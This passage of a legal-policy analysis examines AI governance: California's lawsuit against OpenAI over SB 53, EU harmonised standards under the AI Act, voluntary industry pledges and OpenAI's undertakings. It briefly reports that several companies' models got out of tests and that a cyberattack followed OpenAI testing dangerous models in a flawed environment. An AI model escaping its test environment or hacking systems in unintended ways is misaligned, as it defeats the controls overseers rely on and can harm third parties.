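The surrounding clauses make OpenAI's argument even harder to sustain, because they show that the legislators knew how to displace other rules when they wanted to. SB 53 overrides rules that cities or counties adopted after the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also has a small safe harbour, under which a developer that follows a federal reporting standard approved by California's Office of Emergency Services counts as complying with SB 53's own incident-reporting rules. Neither provision mentions consumer protection or nuisance.

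Nuisance has a separate and even stricter rule. Under California's Civil Code, an activity is exempt from nuisance claims only if a statute expressly authorises it, and SB 53 does not expressly authorise any testing.

The state may struggle to show harm to a considerable number of people in California, because most of the known victims outside OpenAI, including the Australian government, do not appear to be Californian. It also has to show that the July attack was more than bad luck. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also points to OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade.

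The meaning of "unfair" is uncertain too. *Cel-Tech* defined it for disputes between competitors, and California's appeals courts have disagreed about its meaning in other cases. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, while others ask whether the practice offends a policy that legislators have declared. Under the second approach, the state could cite SB 53's opening findings as declared policy, much as Florida cites federal statutes. Those findings include a statement that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", in proportion to foreseeable risks.

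### Whether the suit takes back what companies won

SB 53 replaced the test of "unreasonable" risk in the vetoed SB 1047 with published plans. One argument is that the public nuisance claim brings back something like that test, because a judge has to weigh the danger of OpenAI's testing against its value. A company could then meet every requirement of SB 53 and still not know whether its testing was lawful.

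The legislative record gives this view some support. California Assembly committee staff called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and described transparency as "the means" of ensuring safety and accountability. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) said in its headline that the law had traded away safety and liability provisions. If companies accepted publication duties to avoid liability, a broad nuisance ruling would leave them with the duties and take away much of what they got in return.

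This argument's weakness is that the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law would still have applied to companies if they had defeated SB 53 altogether. The companies won a statute without a state safety standard, and they still have that statute. Protection from these other laws was never part of the negotiations, and the companies could read the clause that preserved them.

They also had warning. In September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, Bonta said of AI companies that "all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply". The San Francisco Standard quoted him in an article about children's safety, *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025), but he did not limit the remark to children. The stated purpose of SB 53 also gave legislators little reason to settle who pays when something goes wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi,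 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy.

SB 53 therefore probably does not stop the state from suing, and the suit by itself does not depart from the compromise, because nobody is reading new duties into SB 53. Two possible outcomes would come closer to undoing the compromise.

SB 53 exempts misleading statements made in good faith, but the Unfair Competition Law has no equivalent exemption when the state brings the case. A statement can be "fraudulent" under that law if the public is likely to be misled, whatever the company believed. OpenAI could therefore be liable under the general law for a statement that SB 53 excuses. The clause preserving other law probably allows this, since the exemption is limited to SB 53's own ban. But it would greatly reduce the value of a concession that companies obtained late in the negotiations, and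 it would be fairer for the court to set low or zero penalties for good-faith statements.

The other concerns the court's order. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require OpenAI to improve its monitoring of agents and adopt other safeguards. An order to monitor tests would not conflict with the bargain, especially as OpenAI has asked for a similar duty in law. An order for yearly outside audits would impose on OpenAI a requirement that the Legislature removed from SB 53. A judge may impose more on a company that has broken the law than legislators imposed on companies in general, but should order audits only on evidence that this company needs them, not out of preference for the version of the bill that failed.

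Ho also expects the case could force OpenAI to hand over documents that explain more fully what happened. SB 53 would have produced little of this information, because the state did not consider the attack reportable, and the statute exempts incident reports from California's public records law anyway. Myrow cautions that the information may never come out if the parties settle before trial.

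## Technical standards and the courts

SB 53 lets AI developers write most of the detail of their own duties. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, EU legislators left much of the detail to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their committees turn the AI Act's general terms into requirements that providers can check their systems against. The Court of Justice treats a standard as part of EU law once the Commission has cited it.

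### One duty, from the Act to a draft standard

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the risks it can reasonably foresee and reduce them until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes that judgment or how much risk is acceptable, so, as with "appropriate" in the Code of Practice, it is unclear how much the provider must do.

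The European Commission first asked for standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced that request in 2025. According to the Commission, the standards cover subjects including risk management, data quality and human oversight. A working group of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, wrote the risk management draft. National standards bodies appoint the group's experts, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the group.

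CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for public comment in May 2026. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Negotiators left open who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under the draft, the provider estimates and reduces each risk, then decides whether the remaining risk meets its own criteria.

There is a good argument for leaving acceptable risk levels out of the draft standard. Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for managing risk, and a standard that fixed how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject would settle a political question that engineers have no mandate to decide. Makers of medical devices have long worked this way under ISO 14971, and the draft repeats that standard's sentence on acceptable risk levels almost word for word.

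The 2012 European edition of the medical standard came with annexes listing seven points on which the standard departed from EU medical device law. One was that it let manufacturers decide which risks were acceptable, while the law required them to reduce every risk as far as possible. The AI Act similarly requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A final AI standard would therefore fall short of the Act if it let providers stop reducing a risk once it met their own criteria.

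The draft's method works better for injuries than for harm to fundamental rights. The draft treats risk as the probability and severity of harm, which are easier to estimate for a failing pacemaker than for discrimination. Its guidance on setting criteria for interference with rights is in an annex marked "informative", so that guidance contains no requirements.

The draft also changes some of the Act's definitions. In the Act, a serious incident can be a breach of obligations under "Union law" that protect fundamental rights. The draft refers instead to "applicable regulatory requirements", although its note on differences from the Act's definition mentions only the removal of the words "means an". The new phrase may be broader, because it can cover national law. The Act's definition still governs the legal duty to report, but an engineer working from the standard will use the draft's.

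### Who votes on the way to the Official Journal

Few of the people who decide on a standard took part in negotiating the Act. In February 2026, the European Commission described most of the decision process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

| Step | Who decides | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission, with a committee of member states; CEN and CENELEC may refuse | Which duties get a standard |
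| Drafting | Working group experts, by consensus | Who judges a risk, and on what evidence |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies vote; anyone may comment through them | Normally, the text |
| Formal Vote | National standards bodies | Whether CEN and CENELEC adopt the text |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | Whether the standard brings a presumption of conformity |
| Objection after citation | Parliament or a member state objects; Commission decides | Whether the citation stays, with or without restrictions |

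CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU. Since July 2023, EU law has allowed only national bodies from the European Economic Area to make decisions on standards that the Commission requests, so the British and Turkish bodies can contribute but cannot decide. Organisations representing consumers, trade unions, environmental interests and small firms can send experts to any working group and comment at every stage, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026), but they sit on the committees as observers.

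Seven Commission officials also attend as observers. They explain what the Act requires and comment on drafts, which probably gives them more influence than many people with a vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and objected to, among other things, how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the Commission also reviewed an overview of the standards before its public enquiry.

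In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened the process for this committee. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the national bodies supported a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the Formal Vote and leave the comments for the next version.

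A consumer group that finds a fault during the enquiry can persuade national bodies to reject the whole draft, but it can no longer expect them to correct one clause, and the uncorrected version may gain legal effect. CEN-CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that working groups would still see the drafts for final comments.

The Commission then assesses the finished standard. It may refuse to cite a standard but says it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Its officials use a checklist to assess, among other things, whether a standard is clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and whether it avoids interpreting the law. The risk management draft will have difficulty satisfying both criteria. It leaves room for choice by letting companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but setting a fixed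 level would mean interpreting the word "acceptable" in the law.

If the Commission rejects a standard, it can adopt common specifications, which are its own rules that carry the same presumption. In February it was not planning any, but was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### The dispute over who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and to make consultants disclose their clients.

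The Commission replied that, in a survey the committee launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That does not refute the complaint, because a consultant who works mostly for technology companies might count as independent, and the Commission has no official figures. The membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the standards bodies' code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's affiliations.

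The Commission also argued that the work needs industry's expertise, and that rules against conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but not to keep their names secret, since disclosing an employer would not exclude anyone.

Limited money restricts how far consumer, worker and environmental groups can take part in standards work. The Commission gives the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for standards work of all kinds, and the trade union body ETUC €366,000. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while the environmental body ECOS mostly monitors. The Commission found in an evaluation that long procedures and the cost of taking part remained obstacles for such groups. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers,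 workers and civil society, asks for more funding and clearer governance of technical committees. It also insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights.

Not every outsider is unhappy with the result. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts contributed to the standard from the beginning and presents the standard as a stronger safeguard for consumers.

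The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What is finished and what is late

CEN and CENELEC adopted one AI Act standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that it is the first standard the Commission has cited for the Act.

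The table combines that record with a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). It also draws on two catalogue pages, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *AI Risk Management* from DIN, the German standards body. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
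| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from May 2026; German edition of the draft in October |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency; human oversight | prEN 18229-2; prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Datasets; bias | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

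CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the accelerated standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The drafts are not yet consistent with one another. The risk management draft still relies on a single document about logging, transparency and human oversight, which the committee has since split into three.

Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready. In October the Commission proposed wider reforms that would set clearer deadlines and cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

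People already overstate what the finished standard does. On 23 July, the British standards body BSI said in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that EN 18286 provided "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The standard provided none until the citation almost three months later, and it now does so only for Article 17, on quality management. Article 17 requires the quality system to include risk management under Article 9, but a company that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its risk management meets Article 9.

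Besides shifting the burden of proof, a cited standard can affect who checks a product. A provider of a biometric system that fully applies the relevant harmonised standards may choose to assess the system itself, but without them it needs an outside body to assess it.

### The Court and a Dublin building

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from cracks in the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre. The builder blamed the crushed stone underneath, which contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. It sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, because the contract required stone that met an Irish standard, the national version of a harmonised European one. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether that court could interpret such a standard, given that a private body had written it.

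In an Irish dispute over stone supplied under a private contract, the EU Court of Justice held that it can interpret a harmonised standard whose reference has been published, because such a standard is part of EU law. EU legislation had given the standard its legal effect, and the Commission had requested it, monitored it and published its reference. The Court also confirmed that harmonised standards are not compulsory. A manufacturer may prove that it meets the law in another way, and the standard did not bind the Irish court on how or when to test the stone under the contract.

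The judgment made it harder for the Commission to distance itself from the content of standards. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce. The Ombudsman asked how this position was consistent with the Court's demand for detailed monitoring. The Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that technical content was a matter for the standards bodies.

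### Free access to the text

In 2018, Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned it in March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read standards that are part of the law to learn what it requires and check whether others comply.

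The Court based its ruling on the rules for access to EU documents and did not decide that standards lack copyright, so the standards bodies can still sell them. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 for sale, although anyone may now ask the Commission for it.

The Commission maintains that this right of access starts only when it cites a standard. It argues that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies commercially. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho observed that the Court had taken no position on records of the standard-setting process.

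Anyone can follow the bargaining over the Code of Practice through its published drafts. But someone who wants to know why a technical standard lets a company set its own risk criteria can only buy the draft that went to enquiry, which doesn't show who proposed the clause or what they gave up for it. A court looking for the compromise behind a standard will therefore usually have to rely on its text.

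### A standard weaker or stricter than the Act

Suppose the Commission cites a risk management standard that is too lenient, and a provider of hiring software follows it. A national authority then finds that the software rejects far too many older applicants. The provider is presumed to comply only with the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers, and the authority can still prove that the system breaks the Act.

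Under the Act, the authority must indicate whether the breach results from shortcomings in a harmonised standard. If the Commission agrees, it must start the objection procedure, which can restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. The provider would have to fix the software, though a large fine for following an officially cited standard would be hard to justify.

The Court of Justice could also narrow the gap by interpretation. If the standard requires "objective" criteria, the Court could read that word in the light of Article 9 and hold that criteria which tolerate avoidable discrimination are not objective. Since the standard gets its legal effect from a Commission decision, a national court could probably also ask whether that decision was valid. That would go further than *James Elliott*, which settled only that the Court may interpret standards.

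A standard stricter than the Act creates no new legal duty. If a standard required a yearly outside audit of the risk criteria, a provider could decline the audit and prove its compliance with Article 9 in another way. Campaigners who won such a clause in committee could not enforce it. The Digital Omnibus took machinery with AI safety functions out of the Act's direct scope. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that standards can help manufacturers of this machinery in the meantime, but "cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee".

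Legally, a lenient technical standard threatens the negotiated compromise more than a strict one does, because companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law until someone proves otherwise, while companies are free to ignore a strict one. In practice, small firms may have more trouble with a strict standard. Its optional clauses can be close to compulsory for them, because proving compliance without the standard takes lawyers and tests that large companies can more easily afford.

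### How committees and auditors interpret a standard

Most questions about a standard never reach a court. A company usually asks its national standards body, which can pass the question to the committee that wrote the standard. The ISO committee responsible for ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard, has a formal procedure for such questions. It prefers questions it can answer with yes or no, and it publishes the agreed answers. These answers explain the text but do not amend it, so a committee that wants a different rule has to revise the standard and put the revision to a vote. A committee's answer about a harmonised European standard would not bind the Court of Justice.

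Auditors do most of the interpreting of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including a policy, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. An organisation selects the controls it needs from the 38 listed in an annex and justifies leaving out the others. An auditor then decides whether the justification is good enough. Auditors usually examine the documents first and then actual practice, and the resulting certificate is valid for three years, with yearly checks.

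In practice, a company satisfies a clause requiring a suitable process if its auditor accepts the process as suitable. The company chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor some incentive to be lenient. Accreditation bodies supervise the auditors, and a separate standard on Portail Qualité's list, ISO/IEC 42006 of 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. But audit reports are normally confidential, so one auditor's strict reading does not become a precedent that others have to follow or justify departing from.

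The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve for Article 17 of the AI Act, citing "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the aim of the management system. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so it can include lost revenue or a damaged reputation. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people. For this reason, JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 and excluded "risk faced by organizations" from its risk management draft. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may have useful procedures, but the certificate brings no presumption of conformity under the Act.

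### References to standards in US state laws

American states refer to standards without a check like the Commission's. As passed in 2024, before legislators postponed it, Colorado's AI Act required companies that use high-risk AI to have a reasonable risk management programme. It named ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as measures of what was reasonable. ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission judged unsuitable for Article 17, could therefore help a company in Colorado show that its programme was reasonable.

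Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence against liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. NIST can therefore change the law's effect by revising its profile, without a vote in the state's legislature. Courts will also have to decide what complying with the profile means, since NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance with suggested actions.

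SB 53 requires less. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but the statute does not name any. A developer that makes little use of standards may satisfy this clause by describing that use.

Public.Resource.Org has also fought over access to standards in the United States. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the organization could post standards that the law incorporates, because its non-commercial copying was fair use under copyright law. NIST publishes its framework for free, but ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001, so anyone checking a company's claim to follow the ISO standard normally has to buy a copy.

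## Voluntary pledges, undertakings and the Council of Europe treaty

A voluntary pledge has no legal effect of its own, unlike a technical standard that the Commission has cited. Unless another law gives the pledge legal force, anyone who disagrees with a signatory's interpretation can only publish a different one.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from seven AI companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included having both staff and outsiders attack the companies' models to find flaws, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

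The White House did not assign anyone to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text, and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

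The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The weakest item was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this item, but only 17% fits the company scores it lists.)

These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights, so a company that scored zero on weight security may have protections it did not disclose. Some high scores are equally unreliable. Companies averaged 92% on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, largely because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to those that make no audio or image models.

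The two scorers at first agreed on only about three quarters of the 480 judgments, and Wang and colleagues give ambiguous wording as a main reason. For example, one commitment was to work on "protecting children", and they gave Meta the point for its partnerships with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have refused the point without misreading the commitment, and no authority exists to decide which reading is correct.

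### Google's Seoul pledge and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and others joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the commitments' eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories promise to assess risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below those thresholds.

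Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, Google published a short model card 22 days later and a 17-page version with specific test results on 28 April. In August about 60 British parliamentarians signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK to the head of Google DeepMind. The letter accused the company of failing to honour the pledge. Google replied that it was fulfilling the pledge.

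| Wording of the pledge | Critics' reading | Case for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph I: assess risks "before deploying", considering outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Anyone could use the model from 25 March, so Google had deployed it | Google said it had tested the model before release, and the paragraph does not require publication |
| Paragraph VII: "public transparency on the implementation" of the earlier paragraphs | The public needed the report at release | The paragraph sets no deadline, and Google regarded the March version as "experimental" |
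| Paragraph VIII: explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help to assess risks | Google would not say whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model | Google named the institute and three other testers in August |

Google's defence is strongest on paragraph I. Even the campaigners' background document, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claims only that Google broke the paragraph's "spirit". The "experimental" label is a much weaker defence, because the pledge has no exception for experimental releases and Google had already given the model to all its free users, saying it wanted to get it to more people quickly.

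The critics have a stronger case under paragraph VIII. The words "if at all" allow a company to involve no outsiders, but it must still say whether it did. Google could argue that a general description of its testing was enough and that it owed no details about a particular model. But it eventually confirmed that the British institute had received the model only after release. The paragraph is meant to bring out this kind of fact, and Google withheld it for five months.

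Critics might have had a stronger case under the older White House pledge. As Nolan and Kahn (2025) note in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Google promised in 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the state of the art, and the reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted". Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was not powerful enough for the pledge to apply.

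OpenAI instead relied on the scope of the pledge. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model" and that OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The text supports that reading, since the Seoul pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under the same reading, a company with one very strong model can release a slightly weaker one to millions of people without having to publish a report.

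An introductory passage in the Seoul text allows signatories' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if they publish their reasons. Read literally, this lets a company revise any paragraph by announcement, including the promise not to develop a model it cannot make safe. On a narrower reading, companies may change their methods but not the outcomes they promised. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, which is easy to reconcile with the pledge on the literal reading but difficult on the narrower one. The narrower reading seems better, because a promise that a company can cancel at will is hardly a promise, but no one can make a signatory accept it.

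Governments may know more than the public does. Paragraph VII tells companies to share details they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they have their headquarters, which for Google is the United States. It does not specify which details, a question that Belfield (2025) takes up in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

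### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, after several of the companies disclosed that their models had got out of tests. The accord uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it.

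Each company promises to "implement robust internal controls", to have an internal team check them, to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and to have an independent committee of its board receive the reports. The controls must monitor models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and "ensure" that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

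The more natural reading of the clause is that it describes what the controls are for, so a company with serious controls that fail once has kept its word. A strict reading of "ensure" would make every escape a breach. The word "robust" sets no minimum, but a company that learns how its model escaped and then runs the same test in the same environment would struggle to call its controls robust.

The accord is clearer than the EU's AI Act about prototypes. Monitoring applies "during training and deployment", and the clause on hacking has no time limit, so a signatory cannot easily claim that a prototype falls outside it. The companies may spend years defending an exemption under the binding AI Act that they gave up in the voluntary accord.

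A team the company employs, an auditor it hires and a committee of its board judge whether it complies. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no penalty, names no supervising agency and sets no standards for what an auditor must test. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", presumably by the company, so it could approve weak controls that work as designed.

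The politicians at the signing disagreed about what the accord was. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said that regulation by the Justice Department and the FBI came automatically. Those agencies could already prosecute crimes such as unlawful hacking, but they cannot prosecute a company under the accord for having weak controls.

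In early December the companies met administration officials and settled some of the details left open. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls into effect. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance.

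These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor, but its commitments are no firmer. Each company seems to set its own "internal" standards, and a company whose committee never met would not breach the accord if it had aimed to hold the meeting. The signatories and the White House are in effect agreeing on what their own text means, without the campaigners who had asked for binding rules.

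The accord is public, but a separate voluntary framework, under which the federal government reviews frontier models, was still secret when advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Because neither the government nor the companies will release the text, outsiders cannot tell whether either is departing from it.

### How a promise acquires legal force

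The most direct way to enforce a voluntary pledge is through the law against deception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against misleading business practices without proving that the company meant to mislead. The Commission has for years treated a broken promise in a privacy policy as a deceptive practice. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests partly on the same idea.

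A regulator can more easily bring such a case over a company's claim to be keeping a promise than over a vague promise about the future, because the claim is about the present and can be tested against records. Google therefore took a larger legal risk when it said in 2025 that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments than when it signed them. A regulator would still have to show that the statement mattered to consumers, and the commitments probably affect few people's choice of chatbot.

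Investors are more likely to care. A company that goes public in the United States is liable for material false statements in its registration statement, and buyers do not have to prove intent. The usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. This gives Anthropic, which has filed a registration statement, a reason to describe its safety commitments more carefully there than in a blog post.

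Even so, courts often dismiss claims based on general assurances. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that an insurer's statements about its compliance policies were too generic for investors to rely on. The phrase "robust internal controls" seems similarly generic. A false statement that a named auditor had tested the controls and found no serious fault would be specific enough to sue over.

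The third route is contract. A pledge to a government is usually not a contract, because the government gives nothing definite in exchange and neither side intends it to be enforceable in court. But a customer, including a government department buying AI services, can copy the pledge into a purchase agreement. The customer then has a say in what it means and can take a dispute to court, though the remedy benefits only the customer. Memorandums, which are closer to contracts than to pledges, have already worked. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the US government, in both cases because the company had signed a memorandum that let the US AI Safety Institute test its models.

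### OpenAI's undertakings to California and Delaware

An undertaking is a promise to an authority that could otherwise take the promisor to court. OpenAI, which began as a charity, gave undertakings in October 2025 when it reorganised its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charitable assets and could have tried to block the reorganisation.

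In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta described a year-and-a-half investigation and "extensive negotiations". He said the state had "secured concessions" on the use of charitable assets and on safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published a statement of no objection on similar conditions.

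Under the terms, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee answers to the foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

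This is a much stronger instrument than a pledge, because OpenAI received something specific in return and the other party can sue. But directors must ignore profit only on "safety and security" questions, and the company decides first whether, say, shortening a test to meet a launch date is such a question or a commercial one. A strict reading would cover any decision that foreseeably affects risk. OpenAI could answer that almost every decision about a frontier model does, so this reading would leave its shareholders with no influence over anything important, which they would not have accepted.

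A fairly strict reading is probably better, since shortening a safety test is plainly about safety whatever the motive. But the timing favours OpenAI, which got its reorganisation at once. A court would be reluctant to reverse it after investors have bought shares on that basis. The states are receiving their side of the deal gradually, through individual board decisions, and a lenient reading now would leave OpenAI with the whole benefit.

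The parties may not have considered that the power to halt a release, like the Commission's power to withdraw a model, is no use against a prototype that never leaves the company. For such a prototype, the committee would have to rely on its broader authority over safety practices. Encode, the Midas Project and other critics of OpenAI have no standing to enforce the undertakings.

### The Council of Europe convention

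The Framework Convention on AI is the only one of these texts that governments negotiated as international law. The Council of Europe's 46 member states worked on it for two years with the EU, eleven other states including the United States, and representatives of civil society and academia, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The governments disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to apply to public authorities, while the EU wanted it to apply to businesses as well.

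Under the compromise in Article 3, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch government's treaty database lists three declarations on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

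| Party | How it will cover private companies |
|---|---|
| Norway | Applies the treaty's principles and obligations to them |
| EU | Applies the principles and obligations through the AI Act, with other EU law also relevant |
| Ukraine | Takes other appropriate measures, which it does not list |

The EU's choice ties the treaty to a statute that the EU can amend alone. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, and less than two months later the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. This changed how the EU carries out the treaty without changing the treaty's text. The other parties could object that the EU's implementation no longer conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, but they would have a difficult case while many of them have no comparable law.

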